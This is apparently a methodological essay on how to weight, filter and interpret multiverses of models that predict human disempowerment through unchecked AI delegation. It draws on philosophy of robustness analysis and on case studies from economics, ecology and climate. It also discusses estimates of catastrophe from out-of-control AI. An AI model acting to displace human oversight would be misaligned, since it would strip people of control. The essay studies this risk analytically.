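The share in the example changes considerably with the treatment of "no penalty" alone. Let $w$ be the weight on that option, and divide the rest equally among the other three penalties. All specifications with no penalty end in disempowerment, as does one in six under each of the others, so the share is

$$w + \frac{1-w}{6} = \frac{1+5w}{6}.$$

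| Treatment of "no penalty" | Weight $w$ | Share ending in disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 0 | 3/18 (17%) |
| Weight it at 0.1, and the others at 0.3 each | 0.1 | 25% |
| Count it once | 0.25 | 9/24 (38%) |
| Split it into two near-duplicates | 0.4 | 15/30 (50%) |

The near-duplicates could be no penalty and a penalty of 0.05, which is too small to change any outcome. A modeller who found both in the literature could list both in good faith. The equations and the evidence are the same in all four rows, yet the share triples from the first row to the last.

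Dropping or splitting an option is therefore a way of weighting it. Counting all options equally also weights them. Each penalty gets a weight of one quarter only because the modeller happened to list four.

### Why the share is not a probability

Low-Choy and colleagues are willing to read a proportion of universes as a probability. But to calculate the probability of disempowerment, $D$, a modeller needs to know how likely each specification $s$ is to be right:

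$$P(D) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(D \mid s) + P(\text{other})\,P(D \mid \text{other}).$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that specification $s$ describes the world well enough, and "other" means that no specification does. The unweighted share comes from setting every $P(s)$ to 1/24 and $P(\text{other})$ to zero. Listing the specifications doesn't justify either value, so both need a separate argument.

Modellers don't draw specifications at random, so random sampling can't justify weighting them equally. Cantone and Tomaselli (2023), in *Theory and methods of the multiverse*, point out that specifications are added in clusters. If a multiverse has four specifications and the researcher adds a decision with three options, the multiverse gains eight more, all closely related to the first four.

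The possibility that every specification is wrong can matter even more than the weights. Suppose an expert accepts the weights that give 25%, but thinks there is only a 40% chance that any of the 24 specifications is adequate. The multiverse then contributes 0.4 × 25%, or 10 percentage points, to the probability of disempowerment. It gives no information about the remaining 60%, where no specification is adequate, so the total probability could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

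According to a review cited in *IPMAN*, about a quarter of multiverse analyses present their estimates with little attention to the specifications behind them. Critics have called this practice the "manufacturing of doubt". A disempowerment multiverse could just as easily create unwarranted alarm by including several versions of a world without institutions, or unwarranted reassurance by including several versions of a strict regulator.

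### Expert weights

Modellers could ask experts how plausible each option is and weight the specifications accordingly. This requires no data, so it is feasible for disempowerment models, but the experts have to judge combinations as well as single options.

The weighted share can change even if the weights on the individual options stay the same, because it also depends on which options occur together. In this example, no penalty has a weight of 0.1 and each of the other penalty options has 0.3. The three cost curves are equally likely, and competition is as likely to be strong as weak, whatever the other options are. If cost and penalty are also independent of each other, the weighted share is 25%. But skills, tools and regulators may well change together. If each penalty always occurred with the one cost curve that can overcome it, the share would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. If they never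 occurred together, it would be 10%.

Counting how often researchers choose an option is a poor substitute for asking them what they think of it. Cantone and Tomaselli warn against relying on such counts in studies where many teams analyse the same data. A team is more likely to overlook a decision than to add one by mistake, so simple models will be too common. Models of disempowerment that leave out institutions may be common for the same reason.

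### Model averaging and predictive checks

Bayesian model averaging is a method for updating the weights with data. The modeller starts with a prior weight for each specification and multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that specification:

$$P(s \mid \text{data}) \propto P(s)\,P(\text{data} \mid s).$$

The sociologist Adam Slez proposed this for multiverses of regressions, including a version that uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A model whose score is worse than the best by $\Delta$ gets $e^{-\Delta/2}$ times the best model's weight, so a gap of 10 leaves it with less than 1% of that weight. Cristobal Young replied that this weighting amounts to selecting a model, and *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* reports that one model received 94% of the weight in Slez's example. Young also objected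 that a model can fit the available data well and still omit an important variable.

A more basic difficulty for disempowerment models is that nobody has observed the outcome. Without data, the second factor is the same for every specification, so the weights stay at their prior values. A modeller who starts with equal weights gets 9/24 again.

Predictive checks also need data, but use it to discard models instead of weighting them. Riha, Siccha and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis*, tried this on 236 observations from a trial of an epilepsy drug. Their 24 models gave different estimates of the size and even the direction of the drug's effect. They estimated how well each model would predict observations left out of the fitting, and kept the models whose scores they couldn't distinguish from the best. The seven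 remaining models led to similar conclusions. When they expanded the set to 175 models, filtering immediately would have kept only models with unreliable scores, so they recalculated those scores first. This left 29 models.

Riha and colleagues argue that people can agree on criteria for filtering more easily than on what makes a modelling choice reasonable. But their method assumes that the modeller has already dealt with the causal questions. Modellers couldn't have used it to choose between the two accounts of fatigue, which fit the data equally well.

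The historical test proposed earlier, which compares specifications with a past wave of automation, could also be used to exclude some of them. Suppose competition was weak in the past case, and unchecked decisions started at 10% and then died out. Six of the example's 12 combinations of cost and penalty predict this. If competition is strong in the future, two of those six lead to disempowerment, compared with six of the original 12. The test is useful because equations checked under past conditions can then be applied to new ones.

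Filtering complete specifications by their outcomes would be a mistake. In the invented case from earlier, where competition was strong and unchecked decisions levelled off at about two thirds, only three specifications came close to that level. None of them ends in disempowerment, so the share that does would be zero after filtering. No past wave ended in lasting disempowerment, so such a filter tends to reject the specifications that predict it, whether or not they would be right about more capable AI.

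### Separate shares for contested options

The simplest remedy is to report the share of specifications that end in disempowerment under each contested option, and leave the options unweighted. In the example, all six specifications without a penalty end in disempowerment. With a penalty, three of nine do under strong competition and none of nine do under weak competition. Readers who are sure that courts will impose some penalty can ignore the first figure, and those who expect weak competition can see that any of the three penalties is enough to prevent disempowerment in the example.

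*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* shows that pooling specifications can conceal a consistent result. It estimates how much union membership raises wages. Researchers disagree about whether a worker's occupation and industry influence union membership or result from it. In the pooled multiverse, one estimate in five was negative and the result failed a conventional test of robustness. But when rival causal accounts were analyzed separately, the union premium was positive and statistically significant under each of six. Under a seventh, no set of control variables could identify it.

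In a second application, on job training, estimates of the effect on earnings ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of $1,700. The negative estimates came from specifications that left out people's earnings before the programme. Specifications that included those earnings gave gains of around $1,000, and a comparison with experimental results supported these estimates. This outside evidence justified excluding some specifications, but using evidence in this way is usually impossible for disempowerment.

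Separate reporting works best for a few options that readers are likely to disagree about, or that describe different worlds. If every choice is contested, reporting them all separately leaves the modeller with 24 results and no summary.

| Remedy | Result in the example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert weights | 25% if choices are independent, 10% to 55% if cost and penalty may be linked | Judgements about combinations of options |
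| Bayesian model averaging | 9/24 with equal prior weights and no data | Observations to score every specification |
| Predictive checks | 2/6 under strong competition, after the invented test with weak competition | Comparable past cases |
| Separate shares | 6/6 without a penalty, 3/9 with a penalty and strong competition, 0/9 with a penalty and weak competition | Agreement on which options to separate |

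### The reply from those who count equally

People who prefer equal counting reply that weights let the author's opinion back in. Setting a specification's weight to 0.1 can steer the result in much the same way as picking a single specification. *The Many Worlds of Analysis* describes researchers as wanting to be able to say that a result is what the evidence shows and not their own opinion. It also says that the true model is almost never known, which makes it hard to justify favouring one.

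In a political science dispute, Katrin Auspurg criticised the huge multiverse by Ganslmeier and Vlandas and proposed rules for a justified specification, such as excluding inferior estimators and control variables that are themselves consequences of the cause being studied. In one of their applications, only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications met these rules. According to *IPMAN*, the estimates became more stable once most of the unjustified specifications were removed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested", and that narrowing the set may assume away the uncertainty that the analysis is meant to explore.

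A statistical argument also favors large, unweighted sets. Cantone and Tomaselli suggest that independent biases may cancel out when researchers include many specifications, though they say this needs much more evidence. They found limited support for it in their own test, on COVID-19 vaccination and deaths among infected people. The average of 2,880 specifications implied a 54% reduction in the risk of death, while prior knowledge suggested 75% to 80%. Restricting the set to the 576 specifications with one type of estimator gave 82%, and a further restriction overshot to 88%. They could judge these subsets only because they had an outside figure for comparison.

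Errors are even less likely to cancel out in the 24-specification example. If institutions impose a penalty, all six specifications without one are wrong in the same direction, and adding more of them increases the error.

The worry about opinion is still a good reason to distrust a single weighted figure. Del Giudice and Gangestad's answer is that authors should publish the reasons for their judgements as well as the judgements, so that others can challenge them. By that standard, an explicit weight of 0.1 is more transparent than a list with two versions of "no penalty", which expresses an opinion in a place where few readers would look for it. (Who should draw up the list is a separate problem.)

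A modeller can also publish the share as a function of the weight, and let readers supply their own weight. In the example, with the other options weighted equally, the share exceeds one half only if $w$ is above 0.4. Anyone who uses this model to argue that disempowerment is more likely than not must therefore defend a probability above 40% that institutions will impose no penalty.

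## Whether agreement among models is evidence about the world

Weights and separate shares matter because specifications disagree. If every specification in a multiverse ended in disempowerment, the share would be 100% under any weights. But the specifications might agree only because they all contain the same assumption. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about what such agreement can show.

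In the 24-specification example, the six specifications without a penalty are a good test case. They combine weak or strong competition with an oversight cost that is constant, falling or rising. All six assume that firms save money by delegating decisions to AI without oversight, and that cheaper, unchecked work takes business from checked work. In all six, unchecked decisions take over completely.

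### A robust theorem about niches

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that biologists can't avoid unrealistic models. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, and nobody could make sense of the answer. But with a simplified model, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or the simplification. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result a *robust theorem* if the different models lead to similar results.

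His example concerns a species' niche, the range of conditions in which it can live. The theorem is that species evolve broad niches where conditions are uncertain, and specialise where conditions are varied but predictable. The following calculation uses one of his three models with invented numbers. A species has 2 units of fitness to divide between wet and dry conditions, and 60% of conditions are wet. If wet and dry patches lie side by side and each animal visits both, growth depends on the average. The best division then puts both units into wet conditions, which gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If whole years are wet or dry instead, growth multiplies from year to year, and the same division gives $2^{0.6} \times 0^{0.4} = 0$, because a single dry year wipes out the species. The best division now matches the frequencies, with 1.2 units for wet years and 0.8 for dry ones, and the population grows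 by about 2% a year.

Another model compares just two environments and gives every type of organism a tolerance curve of the same shape. The third follows a single gene with two variants, because natural selection doesn't necessarily reach the best arrangement. All three link uncertainty to broader niches.

Levins also described a case where agreement was misleading. Two quite different models implied that species able to multiply quickly have smaller populations on average. He traced both results to a side effect of the equations. A high growth rate $r$ also makes a population $N$ crash faster when it exceeds $K$, the number that the environment can support. Adding a death rate $h$ from outside predators can reverse the result:

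$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{rN(K-N)}{K} - hN.$$

The population now settles at $K(1 - h/r)$, which increases with $r$. With $K = 100$ and $h = 0.5$, it is 50 when $r$ is 1 and 75 when $r$ is 2.

By this standard, the six specifications support a theorem that is robust to changes in the cost curve and the strength of competition. But all six leave out institutions, just as the simple growth model left out predators, and a penalty enters the equation in much the same way as predation. Of the 18 specifications that include a penalty, 15 don't end in disempowerment.

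### What false models can support

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, asked how agreement among models could support a result if the models might all be false. They argued that if we know one of the models is true, a result that all of them imply must also be true. If we know that every model is false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove the result. The models may agree only because of something they have in common.

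Their example of agreement on a falsehood is that every model in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population implies that the population is infinitely large. The six specifications likewise all imply that the share of checked decisions falls to zero in the long run, but their agreement does not require anyone to believe it.

By Orzack and Sober's argument, we can conclude nothing about real disempowerment from the agreement unless we have evidence that one of the six specifications describes the real economy. We lack that evidence, and it will be hard to find because all six leave out courts, regulators and customers who want a person to check the work.

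They also argue that data can support two models without testing a prediction the models share. This happens when different data would have made us reject both models but not doubt the prediction. The six specifications do make some different predictions. The table shows how long the share of unchecked decisions takes to rise from 10% to 50%, in the model's units of time.

| Oversight cost | Weak competition | Strong competition |
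|---|---|---|
| Falling | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Constant | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Rising | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Researchers could compare these times with the records of real firms and pick the specification that fits best. But all six specifications predict disempowerment, so the comparison wouldn't test that prediction.

The philosophers of economics Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) reply in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* that data can also test what the models share. If firms that faced no penalty started checking more of their decisions, all six specifications would be wrong. In their view, modellers need robustness analysis to find out which part of a model such data would count against. They also reject the infinite population as a counterexample, because it is a mathematical convenience and not a result that anyone built the models to learn about.

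### The common core

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objected to sorting whole models into true and false, because almost every useful model is partly both. He divided each model into a core $C$, which all the models share, and a variable part $V_i$. If the core leads to the result $R$ with each of the variable parts, then

$$C\,(V_1 + V_2 + V_3 + \dots) \Rightarrow R,$$

where the plus sign means "or". If the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, the core alone implies the result. If they cover only a wide range, modellers can still claim that the core usually leads to the result, which Levins thought unexciting as mathematics but possibly good biology.

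In the test case, algebra can cover every alternative cost curve at once. Without a penalty, the equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,p\,c(x),$$

and the right-hand side is positive whenever there is some competition and checking costs something. The share of unchecked decisions therefore rises to 1 whatever the shape of the cost curve. Six thousand cost curves would agree just as perfectly as three.

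Agreement among models shows what follows from the core assumptions they share, but not whether those assumptions are true. Levins wrote that agreement strongly supports a conclusion only if we are confident in the part that stays constant across the models. The modeller uses observations to choose the core and the plausible variations, and someone uses them again to test the predictions.

The core of the six specifications could well be false in some industries. Catalini and colleagues argue, for example, that liability makes checking worthwhile in healthcare. Suppose customers pay a premium $g$ for each decision that a person has checked. The bracket in the equation then becomes $p\,(c(x) - g)$. All six specifications still end with every decision unchecked if the premium is below 0.5, but all six return to full oversight if it is above 1.5. A modeller who had started with a high premium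 would therefore have found all six agreeing on the opposite outcome.

### Weisberg's robust theorems

Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) turned Levins's idea into a procedure. The modeller checks whether several models share a result, looks for the structure they have in common, and states a theorem connecting that structure to the result. They then vary the parameters to see how stable the connection is. Weisberg argues that such a theorem can be confirmed to some degree without direct evidence that it is true.

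The usual example is the Volterra principle, which holds that a poison that kills both predators and prey will increase the number of prey relative to predators. In the simplest model, prey ($V$) multiply at rate $r$ and predators ($P$) die at rate $m$, while $a$ and $b$ describe how hunting affects each of them:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = bVP - mP.$$

The prey population $V$ and the predator population $P$ balance when $V = m/b$ and $P = r/a$. The poison raises the predators' death rate $m$ and lowers the prey's growth rate $r$, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators at the new balance. For example, if the populations balance at 100 each when $r = 1$ and $m = 0.5$, a poison that raises $m$ by 0.1 and lowers $r$ by 0.1 shifts the balance to 120 prey and 90 predators.

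Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman argued that multiple predator–prey models imply the Volterra principle. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, extends their results but argues that they come from one general model, not several independent ones. The results of the six specifications likewise all follow from the sign of one expression, so counting them as six separate pieces of support would exaggerate the evidence.

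For the test case, Weisberg's procedure gives a conditional theorem. Other things being equal, if unsupervised delegation is cheaper and cheaper work wins business, unchecked decisions become dominant. Applying the theorem to a particular country requires evidence that both conditions hold there and that no penalty or premium offsets them.

### Simplifications and central causes

Kuorikoski and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into three types. The table gives examples from the six specifications.

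| Type of assumption | Purpose | In the six specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Describe the causes that the modeller wants to study | Unsupervised delegation is cheaper, and cheaper work wins business |
| Galilean | Remove other causes that may also have an effect | Institutions impose no penalty |
| Tractability | Make the mathematics manageable | Every cost curve is a straight line |

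They mainly worry about tractability assumptions, which are often false and impossible to replace with true ones. Their example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. Firms and workers gain from being near each other, but firms compete with their neighbours and have to ship goods to farm workers who can't move. In the model, industry clusters when transport is cheap, large-scale production is efficient and firms have a lot of market power. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg.

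Later economists replaced the melting goods with a linear transport cost, changed the equation for consumers' preferences, and still got the main result, clustering. The new equation was no more realistic than the old one, but it was wrong in a different way. Kuorikoski and colleagues conclude that the clustering is less likely to be an artefact of either set of assumptions.

When economists added a high cost for transporting farm goods to Krugman's model, industry stayed spread out instead of concentrating. Krugman had deliberately left this cost out to isolate other causes, so Kuorikoski and colleagues interpret the change as the discovery of another cause, not as a fault in the original explanation.

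They could say the same about adding a penalty to the six specifications. The agreement does show that disempowerment in these models doesn't depend on a particular cost curve, and it supports the claim that the competitive mechanism can produce disempowerment when nothing opposes it. It doesn't show that the mechanism will do so in a country with courts. They add that agreement would have no value as evidence if the substantial assumptions had no empirical merit.

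### Independence among models

Agreement between sources is most valuable as evidence when their errors are independent. Two thermometers that agree are good evidence about the temperature unless the same fault affects both. Models on the same topic nearly always share assumptions, so Kuorikoski and colleagues ask only that the models' simplifications be independent, meaning that a modeller has no positive reason to think that if one simplification distorts the result, the others do too.

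An invented calculation shows how much this matters for a simulation too complicated for a proof. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 50% chance that the core itself produces disempowerment in the simulation. If it doesn't, each simplification has a 30% chance of producing that outcome by accident. The modeller also gives the core a 40% chance of describing the real economy, and treats this as a separate question.

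| Evidence | Chance that the core produces disempowerment | Chance that it does and also describes the economy |
|---|---|---|
| No models yet | 50% | 20% |
| Six models agree, but all share one possible flaw | 77% | 31% |
| Six models agree, with independent simplifications | 99.9% | 40% |

With a shared flaw, the second to sixth models add nothing to the first. Even with independent simplifications, the last column can't exceed 40% however many models agree. Only evidence about the core itself can raise that limit. (Disempowerment could also happen in ways that the core doesn't describe, so these figures aren't its total probability.)

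A shared flaw can be hard to notice. Many different models of evolution agreed that selection between groups has no causal effect. The philosopher William Wimsatt argued that they agreed because they all shared an implicit bias towards explaining everything at a lower level. Models of disempowerment could have a similar problem if their authors all learned to represent competition the same way.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, think that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, summarise the critique as two objections: robust theorems can't specify causal mechanisms, and models are rarely independent in the way the method requires. The first objection arises because modellers often replace one false assumption with another and never *discharge* it by showing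 that the result holds without it. A theorem that depends on a false assumption doesn't show what the models' shared core would do in the real world. Defenders may reply that some false assumptions are nearly true, but Odenbaugh and Alexandrova answer that many aren't even close.

*Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) offers a partial answer. Sometimes a set of false assumptions covers every possibility, and modellers can then discharge them all together, even though none is true. The proof for the six specifications does this for the cost curve, because it holds for any positive cost, but not for institutions, because all six specifications make the same assumption about them.

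Odenbaugh and Alexandrova treat robustness analysis as a method of discovery. On their view, the six specifications can give us a hypothesis worth testing, namely that cheaper unchecked work displaces checked work. To confirm it, someone would have to intervene, for example by lifting a human-check requirement in some regions and watching what firms do. If unchecked decisions then spread, the evidence for the hypothesis would be the experiment, not the agreement among the models.

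Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, reaches a similar position on simulations. A highly idealised simulation, when first proposed, usually explains only how something could happen, and the conditions under which it would happen remain unclear. Checks on the model can clarify those conditions, and the results of several well-known simulations did not hold when other researchers changed the assumptions.

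### Rival explanations of the agreement

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, bases his account of diversity on explanation and rejects the usual attempts to define it in formal terms. On his account, the value of new agreement depends on which rival explanations are still open. Suppose an astronomer sees a smudge near a star, which could be a gas cloud or dirt on the lens. Looking again through the same telescope doesn't help, but a second telescope can rule out the dirt. A third and fourth telescope add little unless they rule out something else, such as atmospheric distortion.

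The six specifications have at least three rivals to rule out before we could credit their agreement to a real danger.

| Possible reason for the agreement | Change that could rule it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cost curves are straight lines | Use any other positive curve | Every decision still ends up unchecked, so this reason is ruled out |
| Institutions impose no penalty | Add one of the three penalties | Only 3 of 18 specifications end in disempowerment |
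| Customers pay nothing extra for checked work | Add a premium above 1.5 | All six return to full oversight |

By Schupbach's account, the agreement lets us reject the first rival explanation, so a seventh cost curve would add almost nothing. But we can't yet prefer the explanation that unsupervised delegation really is dangerous. A model with realistic institutions that still ended in disempowerment would be much more informative than another curve.

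If there is a gas cloud, it helps cause what the astronomer sees through the telescopes, but a future loss of human influence doesn't cause a model's output. That output follows from the model's assumptions whether or not the loss ever happens. The truth of the conclusion can therefore explain the models' agreement only indirectly, if the modellers based their assumptions on evidence about how firms behave. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, also argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the agreement is among models.

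### Assumptions chosen for their conclusions

A modeller may also have picked the central assumption because of the conclusion it produces. In *Chameleons* (2014), the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer argues that a theorist who wants a particular conclusion can usually find assumptions that lead to it. He calls a model a chameleon if people use it to draw lessons about the real world but defend it as only a theoretical exercise when critics question its assumptions. He recommends comparing the assumptions with what we already know about the world before taking the conclusion seriously.

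Pfleiderer's standard is stricter than normal practice in economics. Kuorikoski and colleagues observe that economics journals publish criticism of an unrealistic assumption only when it comes with an alternative model that shows whether the assumption matters. They consider this a reasonable response to uncertainty about which false assumptions do harm. Pfleiderer wouldn't require an alternative model if the central assumption already conflicts with the evidence.

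The premium for checked work shows why his warning applies to a multiverse as well as to a single model. A modeller who wants to alarm people can set the premium at zero, and one who wants to reassure them can set it at 2. Each can then vary the cost curve and the strength of competition, publish every result, and truthfully report that all six specifications agree. A reader who looked only at the specification curve would see nothing wrong.

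By Pfleiderer's argument, we can't conclude anything from either set until someone has checked whether unsupervised delegation is still cheaper after a firm has paid for its mistakes and lost the customers who wanted a human check, and whether the cheaper firms in an industry grow at the expense of the rest. The answers probably differ between hospitals and online advertising, so measuring the premium in a few industries would be more useful than adding more cost curves.

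## What happened when the structure of other models was varied

Modellers in several fields have changed the structure of an established model and recorded the effect on its conclusion. Their results show which kinds of assumption tend to matter, and so which ones someone building a multiverse of disempowerment models should examine first.

### The Zollman effect

Zollman (2007) simulated a scientific community and found that, in some contexts, it was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results. But the more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer.

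In the simulations Šešelja describes, each scientist starts with random degrees of belief in two rival hypotheses, one of which succeeds more often. In every round, scientists work on whichever hypothesis they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Zollman compared different networks and found that a cycle, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, did better than a complete graph, in which everyone hears from everyone. In a complete graph, a run of unlucky results for the better hypothesis reaches everyone at once. If they all abandon it, nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. In a cycle, those results spread slowly, so some scientists are probably still testing the better hypothesis.

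An invented example shows when bad luck is likely. Suppose an old treatment works for half of all patients and a new one works slightly better. The table gives the chance that the new treatment works for fewer than half of the patients in one scientist's trial.

| True success rate of the new treatment | 10 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 35% | 25% |
| 60% | 17% | Practically zero |

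Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the parameter values in Zollman's model (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) and found that reducing communication helped in only a small part of the range. It helped only when the two hypotheses were nearly equally good, the community was small, and each round produced little data. Misleading results are common under those conditions. The three argue that only robust results should lead to advice for real scientists, and they call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

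That test kept Zollman's equations, but Frey and Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed the assumptions. Their code includes Zollman's model as a special case so that others can check the comparison. When they made the scientists hesitate before dropping a hypothesis they had been working on, the cycle lost its advantage, even in the difficult conditions where Rosenstock's group had found the effect. Letting the scientists criticise each other's work did not by itself remove the advantage.

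Other structural changes had mixed results. David Lazer and Allan Friedman had agents search a large space of solutions, and sparse networks again did better on complex tasks. In a later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists occasionally obtained results about the hypothesis they weren't pursuing. The more often this happened, the more communication helped. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues simulated scientists exploring a map of arguments, where working on one theory also reveals objections raised by its rival. More communication helped under various conditions, partly because poorly connected scientists never heard about the flaws in their own theory.

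Šešelja traces most of these differences to the assumption that scientists who use one idea learn nothing about the alternatives. The experiments with human participants that she reviews follow the same pattern. In two of them, less connected groups solved problems better, but in a third, where participants could keep searching individually for better solutions, more connected groups did better. The assumption that mattered in the simulations seems to matter for people too, although there were only three experiments and they differed in other ways.

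The time horizon also affects which network does better. Zollman found that if scientists start with extreme beliefs, they stick to their hypotheses long enough for bad luck to average out, and the complete graph beats the cycle. But he got this result by stopping the simulation after a fixed number of rounds. With enough time, every network in that version reaches the correct hypothesis.

### One interest-rate rule in many economies

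Economists have made this kind of comparison routine. Their models of national economies differ in how people form expectations, how slowly prices change, and whether banks are included. Each model usually has its own rule for how the central bank sets interest rates, so two models may give different results because of the rule rather than how they represent the economy. Wieland, Cwik and colleagues (2012), in *A New Comparative Approach to Macroeconomic Modeling and Policy Analysis*, presented a database that solves this problem by giving the models a set of common variables, so a user can replace every model's own rule with the same one. The Macroeconomic Model Data Base now holds well over 100 models.

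One widely used rule, which John Taylor proposed in 1993, sets the interest rate at

$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5y,$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $y$ is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above normal, the central bank sets a rate of 7.5% in every model. Any difference in what happens next must then come from the rest of the model.

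*Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models* (Taylor and Wieland, 2012) used the database to compare three well-known models of the US economy. An unexpected change in the interest rate had very similar effects in all three, despite large differences in their structure. But the best rule for setting the interest rate differed widely between models. A rule tuned to one model could do badly in another if it changed the interest rate gradually and responded to the growth of output. Rules that responded to the level of output and didn't smooth the interest rate were more robust, and rules chosen for their average performance across the three models were better still.

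The three models therefore gave similar results on one question and different results on another. The similar results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because economists had fitted all three models to US data. The design would still work well for studying disempowerment. A modeller could replace the institutions in each published model with the same regulator and check whether it preserves human influence in each.

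### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the total harm, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon Due to Structural Model Variation and Uncertainties*, collected 1,823 published estimates from 147 studies. With the most extreme values left out, the estimates averaged $132 for a tonne emitted in 2020.

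Moore and colleagues then analysed which features of the models explained the differences. Persistent damage was among the most important. In many models, a hot year reduces only that year's output. If heat reduces economic growth instead, each loss carries over into every later year. Suppose a hot year lowers output by 1%. If output recovers the next year, the total loss is 1% of one year's income. If output stays 1% lower than it would have been, the losses add up to 50% of a year's income after 50 years, before discounting.

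Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies. These experts thought the published models included such structural features too rarely. To correct for this, the team trained a random forest to predict an estimate from a model's features, then used it to generate a new distribution with the mix of features the experts considered appropriate. This applied the expert weighting described earlier to a real literature. The average more than doubled, to $283, with a 5% to 95% range of $32 to $874. Structure does not account for all of the increase, because the new distribution also reflects the experts' views about discounting.

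### Farmers who decide in different ways

*Increasing behavioral richness and managing structural uncertainty in social-ecological system agent-based models* (Magliocca, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) replaced the decision rule in a simulation of farming on 2,172 parcels of land in part of Alabama. Every year, farmers choose what to produce and whether to irrigate, and those who lose money may sell their land. Anyone who sells leaves farming for good, so the simulation includes an irreversible loss, though a much smaller one than human disempowerment.

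The design crossed three structural or external factors.

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| How farmers decide | At random; settle for good enough; maximise profit; avoid large losses; also give extra weight to outcomes that stand out |
| Whom they learn from | Neighbours; neighbours who are similar to them; neighbours and farmers with the same type of production |
| External conditions | Constant; varying prices; varying rainfall |

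This gives 45 combinations, and Magliocca and colleagues ran each one 30 times. The share of farmers who left ranged from zero to nearly 90%. No farmers left when they settled for a good-enough option, whatever network they had. The share was highest under the two rules that take account of risk, when prices varied, and in those cases the network made a very large difference.

| Network, with risk-based decisions and varying prices | Farmers who left | Farmers growing rain-fed horticultural crops |
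|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 89.5% | 8.2% |
| Similar neighbours | 47.0% | 38.9% |
| Same type of production | 12.4% | 60.2% |

Magliocca and colleagues suggest that fear of losses spreads among neighbours and reinforces itself, whereas farmers copy methods that work when they hear from others with the same kind of farm. Under the other three decision rules, the network hardly affected farmers' choices. A modeller who had tested different networks only on profit-maximising farmers, the usual assumption in such simulations, would have concluded that networks don't matter. In the 24-specification example, oversight cost also had an effect that showed up only under some of the other assumptions.

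In each of the 45 combinations, every farmer follows the same rule. Magliocca and colleagues also built a version in which farmers choose among the rules according to how well each has worked for them. This version was consistently among the best at reproducing the area of land planted, but it did poorly on irrigation. It classified 91.4% of parcels correctly, whereas predicting no irrigation anywhere would have been right for 98.2%. The reference data contained only 40 irrigated parcels, and the simulation found five of them and wrongly marked another 152 parcels as irrigated. Magliocca and colleagues still prefer this version because it shows how different kinds of farmer influence each other, and they warn that the reference data probably understate irrigation.

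Their preference makes sense if the aim is to understand the process, but it isn't evidence that the mixed version predicts better. The 24 specifications lack a similar mix, since all their firms respond to costs in the same way. Adding a few firms that always keep human checks, or never do, could change how the others behave.

### A race instead of a chain of coin flips

Some estimates of the risk from AI have an even simpler structure than these simulations. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith described an AI catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen, and multiplied their probabilities. Nate Soares objected that one could just as well treat catastrophe as the default and list the steps needed to avoid it. If Carlsmith's structure has six steps that are each 70% likely, the chance of catastrophe is 12%. If avoiding catastrophe instead takes six steps that are each 70% likely, the chance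 of catastrophe is 88%. The steps in the two structures are different, but the estimate changes this much without any change in how likely a typical step is.

A modeller with a background in health economics made a smaller change in a 2023 essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's chain has no dates, so it can't account for other events that might happen before an AI catastrophe. The essay added dates and modelled which would come first, an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe, or a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. The probabilities and dates came from a survey of people interested in AI risk.

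The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, the solution therefore always arrives too late. But the answers varied widely, and about 20% of respondents expected the solution first. The modeller simulated thousands of times which would come first, using dates drawn from the survey and keeping the probability of each step fixed at its average so that only the new structure could change the result. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

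Adding competitors to a race can't improve anyone's chance of winning it, so only the size of this reduction is informative. The size depends on the generous assumptions that people solve alignment in a single step and that the risk then drops to zero. Some of the probability also moved to other disasters, including nuclear war and permanent totalitarian rule. Counting permanent totalitarian rule as disempowerment would make the reduction smaller.

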